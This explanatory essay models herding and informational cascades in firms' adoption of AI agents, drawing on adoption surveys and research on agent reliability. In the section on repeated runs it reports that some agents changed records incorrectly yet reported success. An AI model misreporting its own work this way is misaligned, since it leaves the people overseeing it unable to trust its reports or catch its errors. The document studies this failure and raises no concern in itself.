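# Herding and informational cascades in the deployment of autonomous AI agents

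## AI agents, and the ways a firm can decide to use them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction between steps. Large companies now use agents to process invoices, write software and run help desks, and each company can see that others are doing so. Economists have studied such situations since the early 1990s as herding and informational cascades. Their theory explains how sensible people can settle on a bad option when they choose in turn, each with a little knowledge of their own and able to see what earlier people chose. Whether this is happening with AI agents depends on how a firm comes to trust an agent.

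### What an agent does

When a customer complains to an online shop that a kettle arrived broken, a chatbot can explain the refund policy or draft an apology, but an employee still has to find the order, judge the claim and send the money. An AI agent with access to the shop's systems can read the complaint, look up the order, check the delivery date against the policy, work out the refund, instruct the payment system to pay, write to the customer and close the case. Employees need not look at any of this until someone reviews the accounts.

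Errors matter more in such a chain. If the agent gets each of those seven steps right 98% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes the whole task correctly only about 87% of the time (0.98⁷), unless it notices and repairs some of its own errors. An agent's errors can also be harder to undo. An employee can delete a chatbot's bad draft, but the firm may be unable to recover a payment that an agent sends to the wrong account.

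Reliability covers how often an agent does a task correctly, how consistent it is across repeated runs, and how bad its failures are. Two refund agents might both settle 95% of claims correctly. If one always fails on orders in a foreign currency, the shop can discover this and send those orders to a person. The shop can't do this with the other if it fails unpredictably, treating the same complaint differently on Monday and Tuesday. It also matters a good deal whether the errors are refusals of valid claims or £4,000 refunds for £40 kettles. A firm that hears only that an agent "works" elsewhere doesn't learn most of this.

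Firms seldom hand over such a job all at once. The shop might begin with a pilot, in which the agent proposes refunds and an employee approves each one. In limited use, the agent pays refunds without approval, but only for kitchen goods and only up to £50. In full deployment, it handles every refund claim, and the shop may later widen its permissions by raising the cap or letting it alter customers' accounts. Deployment means giving an agent real work with real permissions, so it starts with the first unsupervised refund, not the pilot. Evidence from each step is only partly relevant to the next. For example, two hundred ordinary claims show very little about how the agent would treat a fraudster who turns up once in five thousand claims.

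Lazzaro (2026) reports in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* that the mining company Freeport-McMoRan ran agents for six months on the invoices for a single product line, worth about $500 million. It found significant savings and now plans to extend the agents to other lines. Other large firms started with many agents. The chief information officer of Kyndryl, a technology services company, told Lazzaro that in the first year "we were all about counting agents". Salesforce, which both sells and uses agents, cut back from hundreds to a few, and a senior vice president conceded that the company had "chased too much all at once". These remarks suggest that a capable firm can deploy many agents before it has settled which are worth having, though they don't show that either company copied anyone.

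### Where a firm's beliefs come from

A firm can judge an agent's reliability from its own tests, from public evidence, or from what other firms do. The results of its own tests are a private signal, meaning evidence that only this firm has. Public evidence, such as benchmark scores, vendors' case studies and news of accidents, is also available to its competitors. Other firms' decisions are indirect evidence. If a rival has deployed a refund agent, its tests presumably went well, although outsiders never see them.

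Researchers found all of these when they interviewed 100 British businesses in spring 2025 for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* (2026). The interviews covered AI in general, not agents in particular. One hotel or catering business would want a financial case, such as a £50,000 purchase that saves £100,000 over two years. A retailer described setting up a "quick, easy, cheap test". The process at a very small technology firm was "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". A small transport business observed that "everyone seems to be using it and everyone is talking about it", while a construction firm preferred to wait for "an established technology". These last two leaned in opposite directions, but both were judging the technology at least partly by how many others had adopted it.

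Many of the adopters also believed that most businesses already used AI and that they would fall behind without it. In the department's own survey of 3,500 businesses, run in the same months, 16% used it. So the impression of a crowd can be a good deal larger than the crowd. (Fear of falling behind is also a motive in its own right, since a firm might hold it while thinking the technology mediocre.)

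Economists use "social learning" to mean changing one's beliefs after observing what others do or what happens to them. It is ordinary and mostly useful. A herd is a run of firms that all make the same choice, for whatever reason. If twenty shops each run a careful pilot, like the result and deploy, they form a herd, and there is nothing wrong with that. In an informational cascade, a firm's best choice is the same whatever its private signal. A twenty-first shop might look at the twenty deployments and reason that, if its own pilot went badly, the pilot would more likely be a fluke than all the other shops would be mistaken. It will then deploy whatever its pilot shows. But it cannot see whether the twenty shops tested the agent or whether eighteen of them reasoned the same way it did.

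Following other firms is often good judgement for a single shop. Pilots are small and cost money, their results are noisy, and other firms' choices are free to observe. A shop that gives those choices sensible weight will on average do better than one that ignores them. But a shop that follows regardless of its own evidence gives other firms no new information. Suppose nine shops each run an independent pilot, and each pilot has a 70% chance of being right. If the shops pooled their results and went with the majority, they would be right about 90% of the time. If instead two deploy because of their pilots and the other seven follow, nine deployments rest on two pilots, and nobody else learns what the other seven shops found or could have found. The group may still be right, but it has lost most of its protection against being wrong, even though no individual shop has acted foolishly.

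### How many firms use AI, and how many use agents

In late 2026, a firm that wants to know how many others use AI of any kind can find the most regular count at the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6% of US businesses had used AI, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, so most of the rise is recent. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) averaged the six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

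These shares cover any use of AI, and much of that use is narrow. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found from a supplement to the same survey that 57% of the firms using AI did so in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or IT. Only around 10% of the businesses the Bureau approached for the supplement replied, so the results call for some caution if firms that use AI were more likely to reply.

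The wording of the question matters even more. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the measured share rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* points out that this rise came from firms now counting AI use in marketing, administration and finance, rather than from a sudden uptake of AI. On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", so comparisons across that date will also need care.

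British official figures are somewhat higher. The Office for National Statistics put the share at 35% in June 2026 for businesses with ten or more employees, up from 12% in late 2023, though only a tenth of these users described their use as extensive. In the government's separate telephone survey, the share doubled in a year, from 16% to 32% (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). The second round of that survey, published in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, covered 3,503 businesses interviewed between January and April.

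Surveys of senior executives and of larger samples across Europe find much higher AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Among euro area firms, the European Central Bank found about 70% in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*. For the United States alone, the execut
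survey found 78%, while the Census Bureau found 18% at about the same time. The Office for National Statistics attributes such gaps partly to the size of the firms in each sample and partly to who answers, since an executive asked about the whole company will count any use anywhere in it. That is a fair explanation, but a manager who has read only one of these numbers will have a badly skewed idea of what competitors are doing.

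There is much less evidence about agents. The Census Bureau long listed "virtual agents" among its examples of AI, but it asks a single yes-or-no question about the whole list. The Office for National Statistics counts some technologies separately, including language models, image processing and robotics, but not agents. The British telephone survey of early 2025 did ask about "agentic AI", and 7% of the businesses using AI had it, or about 1% of all businesses with five or more employees. These figures include trials, because the interviewers asked whether a firm was "currently using it (including piloting)". In a follow-up question, 16% of the 59 firms with agents said they were still piloting them and 78% said they had gone into live use.

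Even these answers are doubtful. About 13% of the 59 firms said they had used agentic AI for more than two years, which seems unlikely for such a new technology. In the longer interviews, few people knew the term and very few could define it. Some respondents were probably thinking of ordinary automation.

*Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution*, from the trade publisher PYMNTS, provides the other available count. In November 2025, PYMNTS's research arm surveyed 60 chief product officers at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. PYMNTS describes agentic AI as able to make real-world decisions and perform tasks "with minimal human oversight", which is close to the definition of an agent given above. The survey found that 12% (about seven companies) were piloting agents, another 12% were using them in production, and 45% had no plans for them. Lazzaro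 cites larger figures published by the consultancy Deloitte in August 2026, when 74% of business leaders expected nearly half of their processes to be redesigned around agents within four years and 16% felt prepared. The 74% figure measures expectations rather than use, and those expectations may themselves come from watching other firms.

Agents have improved a great deal since both surveys of actual use, so neither reflects conditions in late 2026. A firm that wants to know whether its peers have deployed agents must rely largely on announcements, which usually leave out reliability. PYMNTS names seven companies with agent projects, among them Walmart, BMW and JPMorgan Chase, but gives a figure on errors for only one, Uber.

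### Whether firms would have chosen differently

The main question about this adoption is whether firms would have chosen differently had they relied on their own evidence. Suppose a shop has deployed a refund agent. If it had the same pilot results, costs and published evidence on the agent's performance, but didn't know which other firms had adopted, would it still have deployed the agent at the same time and with the same permissions? Permissions matter because the example of others might change no firm's decision to use an agent, yet lead many firms to raise the agent's refund cap from £50 to £500 a year too early.

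If the shop would have deployed the agent without seeing other firms' choices, its place in a long run of adopters is not evidence that they influenced it. If it would have held back, their choices did influence it, but the deployment may still have been right, because the shop's own pilot may have gone badly by chance. Showing harm also requires showing that the agent was not reliable enough for the work. The shop may even have deployed without changing its mind about reliability, because it was losing customers to a rival with faster refunds.

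Adoption figures, such as a quarter of US businesses, do not show whether each firm tested carefully or copied its neighbour. Asking firms for their reasons also has limited value. According to TechInformed, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' stated reasons for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries. Better evidence has to come from settings such as laboratories, where researchers know each chooser's private signal, or from trials that change only what firms know about their peers, as the European Central Bank tried in its December 2025 survey.

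## How a cascade forms, step by step

Two 1992 papers explain how a group of sensible people can lose information in this way. One of them, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), gives the example of a hundred people choosing in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better (51% to 49%), and each person also has a private tip, as reliable as anyone else's. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person reasons that the first person's tip and their own cancel out, so they go by the initial odds and also choose A. The third learns nothing from the second, who would have chosen A with either tip, so they are in the same position as the second. All hundred end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

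In separate work, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch named such episodes "informational cascades" (*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, 1992). Their simplest model is easy to apply to firms and AI agents.

### The first three firms

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A firm gains as much by adopting a reliable agent as it loses by adopting an unreliable one, so it adopts whenever it thinks the agent is more likely to be reliable than not. Each firm runs one pilot, which turns out good or bad. The pilot's precision, p, is the probability that its result is correct, and is between a half and one. The firms decide in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier firms' decisions but not their pilot results. Suppose also that one firm's adoption does not change the agent's value to another, and that all the firms reason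 correctly and know that the others do.

Beliefs are easiest to follow as odds. A good pilot multiplies the odds that the agent is reliable by p/(1−p), and a bad one divides them by the same amount, so a good and a bad pilot cancel exactly. Only the difference d between the numbers of good and bad pilots matters:

P(reliable) = pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1−p)ᵈ)

With p = 0.7, one good pilot gives a belief of 70%, two give 84.5% and three give 92.7%.

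The first firm has only its pilot to go on, so it adopts if the result is good and rejects if the result is bad. Everyone can therefore work out the result from its decision. If the firm adopts, the public belief, which is what an outsider would conclude from what everyone can see, rises to 70%.

If the second firm's pilot is also good, it adopts. If its pilot is bad, the evidence is balanced, and by the usual convention it follows its own pilot and rejects. Either way, its decision also reveals its pilot's result.

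If the first two firms both adopt, the third infers that both had good pilots. With a good pilot of its own it would be 92.7% confident, and with a bad one it would still be 70% confident, so it adopts either way and a cascade begins. The fourth firm knows that the third would have adopted regardless, so it learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position. The same is true of every later firm, so the public belief stays at 84.5% however many firms adopt.

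By the same reasoning, two early rejections start a cascade of rejection. If the first two firms disagree, their pilot results cancel out and the third firm decides as though it were the first.

### How often the cascade is wrong

Because a split returns everyone to the beginning, the firms can be taken in pairs. A pair starts a cascade if its two pilots agree, which happens with probability p² + (1−p)². They are both right with probability p², so the chance that a cascade, once started, is correct is

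p² / (p² + (1−p)²)

With p = 0.7, each pair of firms has a 58% chance of starting a cascade, and the cascade is correct 84.5% of the time. On average, only about 3.4 firms use their own pilots before it begins. After ten firms, the chance that no cascade has started is just over 1%. Less precise pilots delay the cascade only slightly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in their later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that even if the signals are barely better than coin tosses, fewer than four people on average act on their own information before a cascade starts.

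If firms pooled the results of their pilots instead, accuracy would keep rising toward 100% as the number of pilots grew. With p = 0.7, the majority result is right 97.4% of the time for 21 pilots and 99.9% of the time for 51.

| Precision of one pilot (p) | Chance that a pair starts a cascade | Chance that the cascade is correct | Chance that a majority of 21 pooled pilots is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
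| 0.6 | 52% | 69.2% | 82.6% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 84.5% | 97.4% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

A firm in a cascade is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if it relied only on its own pilot. The order of the pilot results, which is a matter of luck, can decide which cascade forms. If four pilots come out good, good, bad, bad, every firm adopts, but if the same results arrive in the opposite order, every firm rejects.

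The exact figures depend on what a firm does when its evidence is balanced. In the 1992 paper, it tosses a coin instead of going by its own pilot. A second adoption is then weaker evidence, since it may have come from the coin, but the third firm still follows if the first two adopt. The chance of a correct cascade falls from 84.5% to about 75%.

It also matters who goes first. Suppose the first firm is a large company whose pilot has a precision of 0.72, while everyone else's has 0.7. If the first firm adopts, a second firm with a bad pilot has slightly weaker evidence than the first, so it adopts too. A cascade begins at once, based on a single pilot and right only 72% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that every firm from the third onwards would be better off if the first were slightly worse informed than the rest rather than slightly better.

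In practice, firms do not adopt in a fixed order. A firm that can wait has a reason to, since it may learn from whoever moves first, but the better informed it is, the less it gains by waiting. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by Zhang in which every firm waits until the one with the most precise signal acts, and then all the others immediately copy it. So even when firms choose when to adopt, a rush of adoption after a long pause can rest on one firm's evidence.

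### When an even chance is not enough

The steps so far assume that a firm adopts an agent if it thinks the agent is more likely to be reliable than not. That threshold is too low for a refund agent with access to the payment system. If a reliable agent would gain a shop £100,000 and an unreliable one would lose it £400,000, the shop should adopt only if it thinks the agent has at least a 0.8 probability of being reliable. At 0.8, the expected gain (0.8 × £100,000) equals the expected loss (0.2 × £400,000).

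With p still at 0.7 and an even prior, the first shop's belief is 70% after a good pilot and 30% after a bad one. Neither reaches 80%, so the shop rejects the agent whatever its pilot shows. The second shop therefore learns nothing from the rejection and does the same, as do all the others. Two good pilots together would justify adoption by raising the belief to 84.5%, and a hundred shops will almost certainly have far more than two. But no shop sees another's result, so they never adopt the agent, even if it is reliable.

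Now suppose that the vendor's published evidence has raised the prior to 70%, as much as one good pilot would. A good pilot raises the first shop's belief to 84.5%, and it adopts. A bad pilot lowers it to 50%, and it rejects. If the first shop rejects, the public belief is 50%, and a cascade of rejection begins because the next shop is in the position just described, where even a good pilot would not lead it to adopt. If the first shop adopts, the public belief rises to 84.5%, and the second shop still goes by its own pilot. A second adoption raises the public belief to 92.7%. A bad pilot would then lower the third shop's belief only to 84.5%, so it adopts whatever its pilot shows, and a cascade of adoption begins. If the second shop rejects instead, the two pilots cancel and the third shop starts from 70%, as the first did.

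One net rejection therefore ends the matter in one direction, while it takes two net adoptions to end it in the other. Let r be the chance that shops end up rejecting a reliable agent. Either the first pilot is bad (0.3), or it is good and the second is bad (0.7 × 0.3) and everything starts again:

r = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × r, so r = 0.3/0.79, or about 38%

For an unreliable agent, the probability of two good pilots in a row is only 0.3 × 0.3, so by the same reasoning the chance of wrongly adopting it is 0.09/0.79, or about 11%. A shop that relied on its prior and its own pilot would make each kind of mistake 30% of the time. Watching others thus makes shops less likely to adopt a bad agent and more likely to turn down a good one. A shop late in the line still makes more money on average, about £30,000 compared with £13,000 if it had used only its own pilot. If it knew whether the agent was reliable,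 it would make £70,000.

In this example, excessive caution is a more common error than excessive enthusiasm. Half of the agents that shops reject in a cascade are reliable. The example assumes that a shop can see rejections as easily as adoptions, which is often untrue. Where mistakes do little harm, firms adopt too readily instead. A firm might adopt an agent that it thinks has only a 0.2 probability of being reliable, perhaps because the agent only sorts incoming mail. If the prior is even, the first firm then adopts even after a bad pilot, so its adoption is no evidence of whether the agent is reliable.

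In each of these cases, a firm's pilot can change its decision only when the public belief is within a certain window. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, shows that in the basic model this window runs from 1−p to p, or from 30% to 70% with the pilots used here. A threshold of 0.8 moves the window to between about 63% and 90%, and a threshold of 0.2 moves it to between about 10% and 37%. Learning continues only while the public belief is inside the window, so with an even prior it never begins at either of these thresholds.

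### Finer choices

A decision to adopt or reject leaves out much of what a firm knows. Suppose instead that each shop sets a refund cap for the agent, and that its best cap is £1,000 multiplied by its belief that the agent is reliable. Starting from even odds, the first shop sets £700 after a good pilot and £300 after a bad one. If the second shop sees a cap of £700, it sets £845 after a good pilot of its own and £500 after a bad one. Later shops can work out each pilot's result from the cap, so they know as much as if all the results had been published, and no cascade can form.

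Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a ceiling on the choices can bring cascades back. If the software allows no cap above £750, every shop whose belief exceeds 75% will choose £750. Once good pilots outnumber bad ones by three, a shop sets the maximum even if its own pilot is bad, and learning stops. With p = 0.7, an unreliable agent ends up permanently at the maximum about 8% of the time, roughly half the 15.5% chance of a wrong cascade when shops can only adopt or reject. A reliable agent always eventually reaches the maximum for good.

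Herding also depends on the payoffs. In Banerjee's formal model, people can choose any point on a line, but only the correct point gives any return. Someone who is slightly less confident in a popular point has no reason to move slightly away from it, so people still herd. Banerjee also remarks that real choices are often coarse for practical reasons, since machines, for example, come in only a few sizes. A firm deploying an AI agent can vary its caps and permissions almost continuously, but outsiders usually hear only that the firm "uses agents", so the choice they observe is coarse.

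According to the survey, adding an attractive middle option can make matters worse if people settle on it too early. A £50 cap might be such an option if it looks sensible to shops whether their pilots went well or badly.

### Pilots that can outweigh the crowd

The other way to escape a cascade is through stronger private evidence. A cascade forms in the basic model because even the worst possible pilot result cannot outweigh two earlier adoptions. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove in the 1992 paper that, under mild conditions, a cascade also forms eventually whenever a pilot has a finite number of possible results. If no cascade ever formed, each decision would keep revealing something about a pilot, and a firm far enough down the line could infer the truth almost with certainty. Its own pilot would then be too weak to change its mind, so the firm would ignore the result, which is what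 happens in a cascade.

The argument fails if there is no limit to how strong a pilot's result can be. Economists call private signals bounded if the belief they produce, starting from an even prior, always stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, and unbounded if that belief can come arbitrarily close to either. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) put this distinction at the centre of the theory. With two states and two choices, firms eventually settle on the right choice if signals are unbounded, but may settle on the wrong one if signals are bounded. With unbounded signals, some later firm will get a result bad enough to make it reject, however many firms have adopted before it, and every firm after it will notice.

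A mistaken run of adoptions can last a long time. Suppose each firm's pilot produces a score between 0 and 1 that equals the probability that the agent is reliable, given an even prior, and that all scores are equally likely before anyone knows the truth. After ten adoptions in a row, the public belief that the agent is reliable is about 95%. If the agent is in fact unreliable, the eleventh firm has a 9% chance of getting a score low enough to reject it. The chance that the first ten firms all adopt an unreliable agent is about 3%. For the first hundred it is 0.3%, and for the first thousand 0.03%.

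So a wrong run is sure to end, but the chance that it lasts for n firms falls only in proportion to 1/n. Wrong runs are rare, but they can be so long that the expected number of firms that adopt the unreliable agent is infinite, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) shows when this happens for a wide class of unbounded signals. If the probability of a private belief below x shrinks like x^α as x approaches zero, the expected number of mistakes is finite when α is less than 1 and infinite otherwise. For it to be finite, near-conclusive results must be fairly common, not just possible. The pilots in this example have α = 1, the smallest value at which the expected number is infinite.

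The strength of a real pilot's evidence can be bounded in one direction but not the other. If a refund agent empties an account during a trial, that is nearly conclusive evidence against it, whereas two hundred correct refunds leave room for doubt. If pilots can give overwhelming evidence against an agent but only moderate evidence for it, mistaken adoption will eventually end, but mistaken rejection may not.

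Reliability also has more than two levels, and the theory for this case is still developing. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, proves that with three or more states, the same signals and preferences can lead to the truth from some starting beliefs and to a wrong herd from others. This cannot happen in the standard two-state model. Chen's condition for avoiding wrong herds is similar to unboundedness but applies to each choice separately. For any choice firms might settle on, private signals must be able to provide arbitrarily strong evidence that it is the wrong one. Otherwise, a wrong herd is possible from at least some starting beliefs.

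### Herds without cascades

In the basic model a cascade always produces a herd, but a herd doesn't require a cascade. Smith and Sørensen (1996) observe in a draft of their paper that cascades may never arise even though herds must. With unbounded signals, for example, firms eventually all make the right choice while each still takes its own pilot into account.

A herd can also be wrong without being a cascade. Suppose a pilot's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the agent is unreliable, and tends to be higher if it is reliable. The signals are bounded, because the best possible score raises an even belief only to 60% and the worst lowers it only to 33%. As firms adopt one after another, the public belief rises towards two-thirds but never reaches it, so a sufficiently bad score would still lead a firm to reject. After ten adoptions, the chance that the eleventh firm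 rejects is 1.4% if the agent is unreliable and 0.7% if it is reliable. The chance of rejection shrinks so fast with each further adoption that the run may well go on for ever, even with an unreliable agent. Theorists call this a limit cascade. To an outsider it looks just like a true cascade, although a single rejection at this stage would return the public belief almost exactly to even.

A cascade is also hard to distinguish from a harmless herd, in which every firm relied on its own tests, because both often produce an unbroken run of adopters. If ten firms ignore each other and run pilots with a precision of 0.95 on a reliable agent, all ten will adopt it about 60% of the time. If the firms instead have a precision of 0.7 and choose in sequence, as in the basic model, all ten will adopt a reliable agent 49% of the time.

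Firms can also keep disagreeing after they have stopped learning from each other. When firms want different things from an agent, an observer cannot tell whether a rejection reflects a bad pilot or different needs. Smith and Sørensen show that beliefs can then settle at a point where no one can learn anything decisive from past choices, while some firms of each type adopt and others reject indefinitely.

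## What a firm can learn by testing an agent, and why it may not test

The calculations so far assumed that a pilot gives a good or bad result and is right 70% of the time. A real pilot gives a shop a count of failures over a number of tasks. How much the shop learns from that count depends on how rare failures are.

### What a hundred tasks can show

Suppose an agent completes n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is q and the tasks are independent, the chance of this happening is (1−q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 refunds without a failure, the agent could still be failing up to 3% of the time. To lower the bound to one failure in 1,000, the shop would need 3,000 refunds in a row without a failure.

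Suppose an agent is equally likely to be good or bad. On average, a good one fails once in 1,000 tasks and a bad one once in 100. Each firm runs a pilot of 100 tasks.

| Pilot result | Chance with a good agent | Chance with a bad agent | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 90.5% | 36.6% | The good agent, by 2.5 to 1 |
| At least one failure | 9.5% | 63.4% | The bad agent, by 6.7 to 1 |

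One clean pilot is weak evidence, because more than a third of bad agents would produce one, but several together are stronger. Suppose shops decide in order, as in the basic model. If the first three all adopt, each must have had a clean pilot, since even the third would have rejected the agent after a failure. The odds are then about 15 to 1 in the agent's favour. A failure in the fourth shop's pilot would cut them only to about 2.3 to 1, so that shop should adopt anyway, and a cascade begins based on the results of just 300 tasks.

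A cascade of rejection takes less evidence to start than a cascade of adoption. If the first shop rejects the agent after a failure in its pilot, a clean pilot at the second shop is not enough to outweigh that rejection. If shops see rejections as well as adoptions, they end up rejecting about 20% of good agents and adopting about 5% of bad ones. A shop that counts failures can do a little better. Exactly one failure is about 4 times as likely with a bad agent as with a good one, but two failures are 41 times as likely, so the fourth shop should reject the agent after two.

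All of this assumes that the shop notices every failure, that the pilot's tasks are a fair sample of the work to come, and that the agent doesn't change afterwards. Recent research gives reasons to doubt each assumption.

### Running the same task again

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. They gave each model 20 attempts at every task and used a program to check the final state of the records. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every attempt had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed fewer than one task in 1,000 all 20 times, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. A firm could find those tasks through repeated testing and assign them to a person. Qwen3.8-27B,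 a smaller model, was much more erratic, completing 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. A single successful demonstration would therefore give a firm almost no evidence of that model's reliability.

A shop also needs the agent to handle different customers with the same kind of complaint. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests this with ten different examples of each type of office task. An agent that succeeded 78.7% of the time handled all ten examples for only 40.6% of the task types.

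The size of the drop varies with the work. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol fell from 61% on single runs to 40% when three runs all had to succeed. In *Bank-World* (2026), one of two models passed 6 of 25 banking tasks on all eight attempts, while the other passed no task all eight times. But *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 fell only from 90% to 82% over three runs on an established customer-service benchmark. Models were much less consistent two years earlier. On a 2024 benchmark of retail tasks, GPT-4o fell from 61% on one attempt to 25% over eight, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026).

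Success rates leave out things a shop needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure four of them: consistency across runs, robustness to changes in wording or tools, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong), and safety (how often it breaks rules and how much harm results). Their consistency score for a task is (2s−1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only slightly.

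The agents mostly coped when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. But the customer-service benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, and reliability improved moderately there. The apparent plateau in reliability comes mostly from the other benchmark, which tests web research and work with files.

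Some failures are also easy to miss. In about a tenth of the failed runs that Li and colleagues classified, the agent had changed the records incorrectly, and sometimes it still reported success. When it did, an employee who read only its closing message would have counted the run as a success.

### From the test to the job

A pilot can mislead if the shop tests the agent on the same cases it used to tune it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, compares agents' scores on cases they could see while working with their scores on hidden ones. Three of the strongest models averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. On nine tasks the visible and hidden cases were of the same kind, and on five of these the gap was at most about 3 points. So a shop can avoid much of the problem by testing on a fresh, representative batch of complaints, though it is hard to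 know what next year's complaints will look like.

Published scores are a less reliable guide to how an agent will perform in a particular firm. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that benchmarks mostly test work outside the occupations where most labour and economic value lie. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 inside one commercial product, scored 64 out of 100, while the same model inside another product scored 53. So a firm that learns which model a rival uses still doesn't know how well the rival's agent works.

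The firms that run agents often have limited evidence themselves of how well the agents work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in pilots or production. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on side-by-side trials, users' feedback and monitoring. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% used human review. Just 39% had compared their agent with existing software or human work. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging their products, and 63% had little confidence that model updates improved them.

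Human review is a perfectly respectable method, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied limited what could go wrong. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. But this changes what a rival should infer from the deployment. A firm may deploy an agent because a person checks its work, without having shown that the agent can do without one. A shop that sees the deployment and removes the person has copied a different decision. (Many of the respondents came from the researchers' own networks and from events for agent builders, so ordinary firms may well test less.)

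### How long a result lasts

A shop that handles 100 claims a day needs a month to collect its 3,000 clean refunds. By then the agent may have changed. Most firms rent the underlying model from a provider, which can alter it, or the instructions and filters around it, without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All offered versioned names, which help a firm ask for the same model each time. Only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. One DeepSeek name covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published evaluation.

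*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes changes in how a provider delivers a model from replacement of the model itself. Either can make an old test result invalid, and a firm can't tell from the result alone that this has happened. A newer model can also perform worse. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 succeeded 65% of the time and the later GPT-6 Astra 58%. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because new ones broke their agents. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that firms treat each update like a new piece of software and block it until it passes their tests, which means paying for the tests again.

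Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, estimate how quickly one firm's evidence about its agent went out of date. The agent conducts video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1, and reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026. The raw scores barely moved because a stricter reviewer had joined partway through. Zhang and Esposito adjusted for this and found that the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation. They also found that its reliability shifted when micro1 had logged no change to the live system. The vendor might have updated the model, micro1 might have changed a setting without recording it, or different people might have been applying for jobs.

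They treat these unexplained movements as a random walk, so uncertainty about the agent grows with the square root of time. The typical movement in a week was 0.086 standard deviations, and the largest change around any of the firm's own updates was 0.20. Without new tests, uncertainty reaches that size after about (0.20/0.086)² = 5.4 weeks, or about five after allowing for the uncertainty left by the last test. After that, the firm couldn't tell whether a change that large had happened. Plausible values range from 1 to 21 weeks, and most of the unexplained movement came in a single jump, so the five-week estimate shouldn't be generalized to other agents. But it does suggest that the visible adoptions in a cascade can also become outdated, since three deployments from the spring are evidence about the agent as it was when those firms tested it.

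### Who pays for the next pilot

A pilot is worth paying for only if some result would change what the firm does. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a 100-task pilot, a good agent would gain a shop £100,000 and a bad one would lose it £100,000. A shop that has seen one rival adopt would expect to gain £42,400 by adopting without a pilot. If it ran the pilot and adopted only after a clean result, it would expect to gain £53,900. The pilot is therefore worth £11,500 to the shop, and the same calculation gives the other values.

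| Adoptions already seen | Value of the shop's own pilot |
|---|---|
| None | £26,900 |
| One | £11,500 |
| Two | £700 |
| Three | Nothing |

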